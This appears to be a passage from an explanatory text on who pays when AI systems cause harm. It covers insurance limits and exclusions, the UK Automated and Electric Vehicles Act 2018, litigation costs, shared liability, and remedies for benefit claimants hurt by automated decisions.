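Liability insurance protects a victim when the defendant can't afford to pay, but only if somebody is liable. If nobody was negligent and the product wasn't defective, neither the firm nor its insurer owes anything. Policies also have exclusions, so an analyst has to read the policy before listing insurance as a safeguard. Standard American general liability policies don't count electronic data as property, so the firm would need separate cover for the photographer's archive. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes harm from generative AI.

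The limit on an insurance policy matters most when one flaw affects many people. If a faulty update deleted the data of 500 strangers and each lost €10,000 as a result, the claims would total €5 million. A policy that pays up to €1 million would cover a fifth of that, and a small supplier might have little other money to pay the rest.

British law separates compensating victims of self-driving cars from deciding who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays people injured while the vehicle is driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This works because drivers already have to carry insurance. Nobody has to insure an AI agent that does office work, although Weil has proposed compulsory insurance for developers of dangerous AI systems.

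Even a victim with a good claim and a solvent defendant may get nothing, because suing costs money. Suppose the photographer has an even chance of winning €30,000 but would spend an unrecoverable €20,000 on lawyers and experts. She would lose €5,000 on average by suing, so she would be better off not doing it. Shared responsibility can also leave part of a loss unpaid. In the Florida case, Tesla did not have to pay the driver's 67% share of the damages. But when several companies are liable for the same damage, the Product Liability Directive lets the victim claim the full amount from any of them.

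If a program wrongly stops a claimant's benefits, she is usually in a weaker position than the photographer. The directive doesn't cover her loss because it is purely financial. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1988), the English Court of Appeal held that officials who decide benefit claims owe claimants no duty of care in negligence, partly because claimants can appeal. A fast appeal and a hardship payment would help her far more than a right to sue, and the agency has to provide both before it runs the program.
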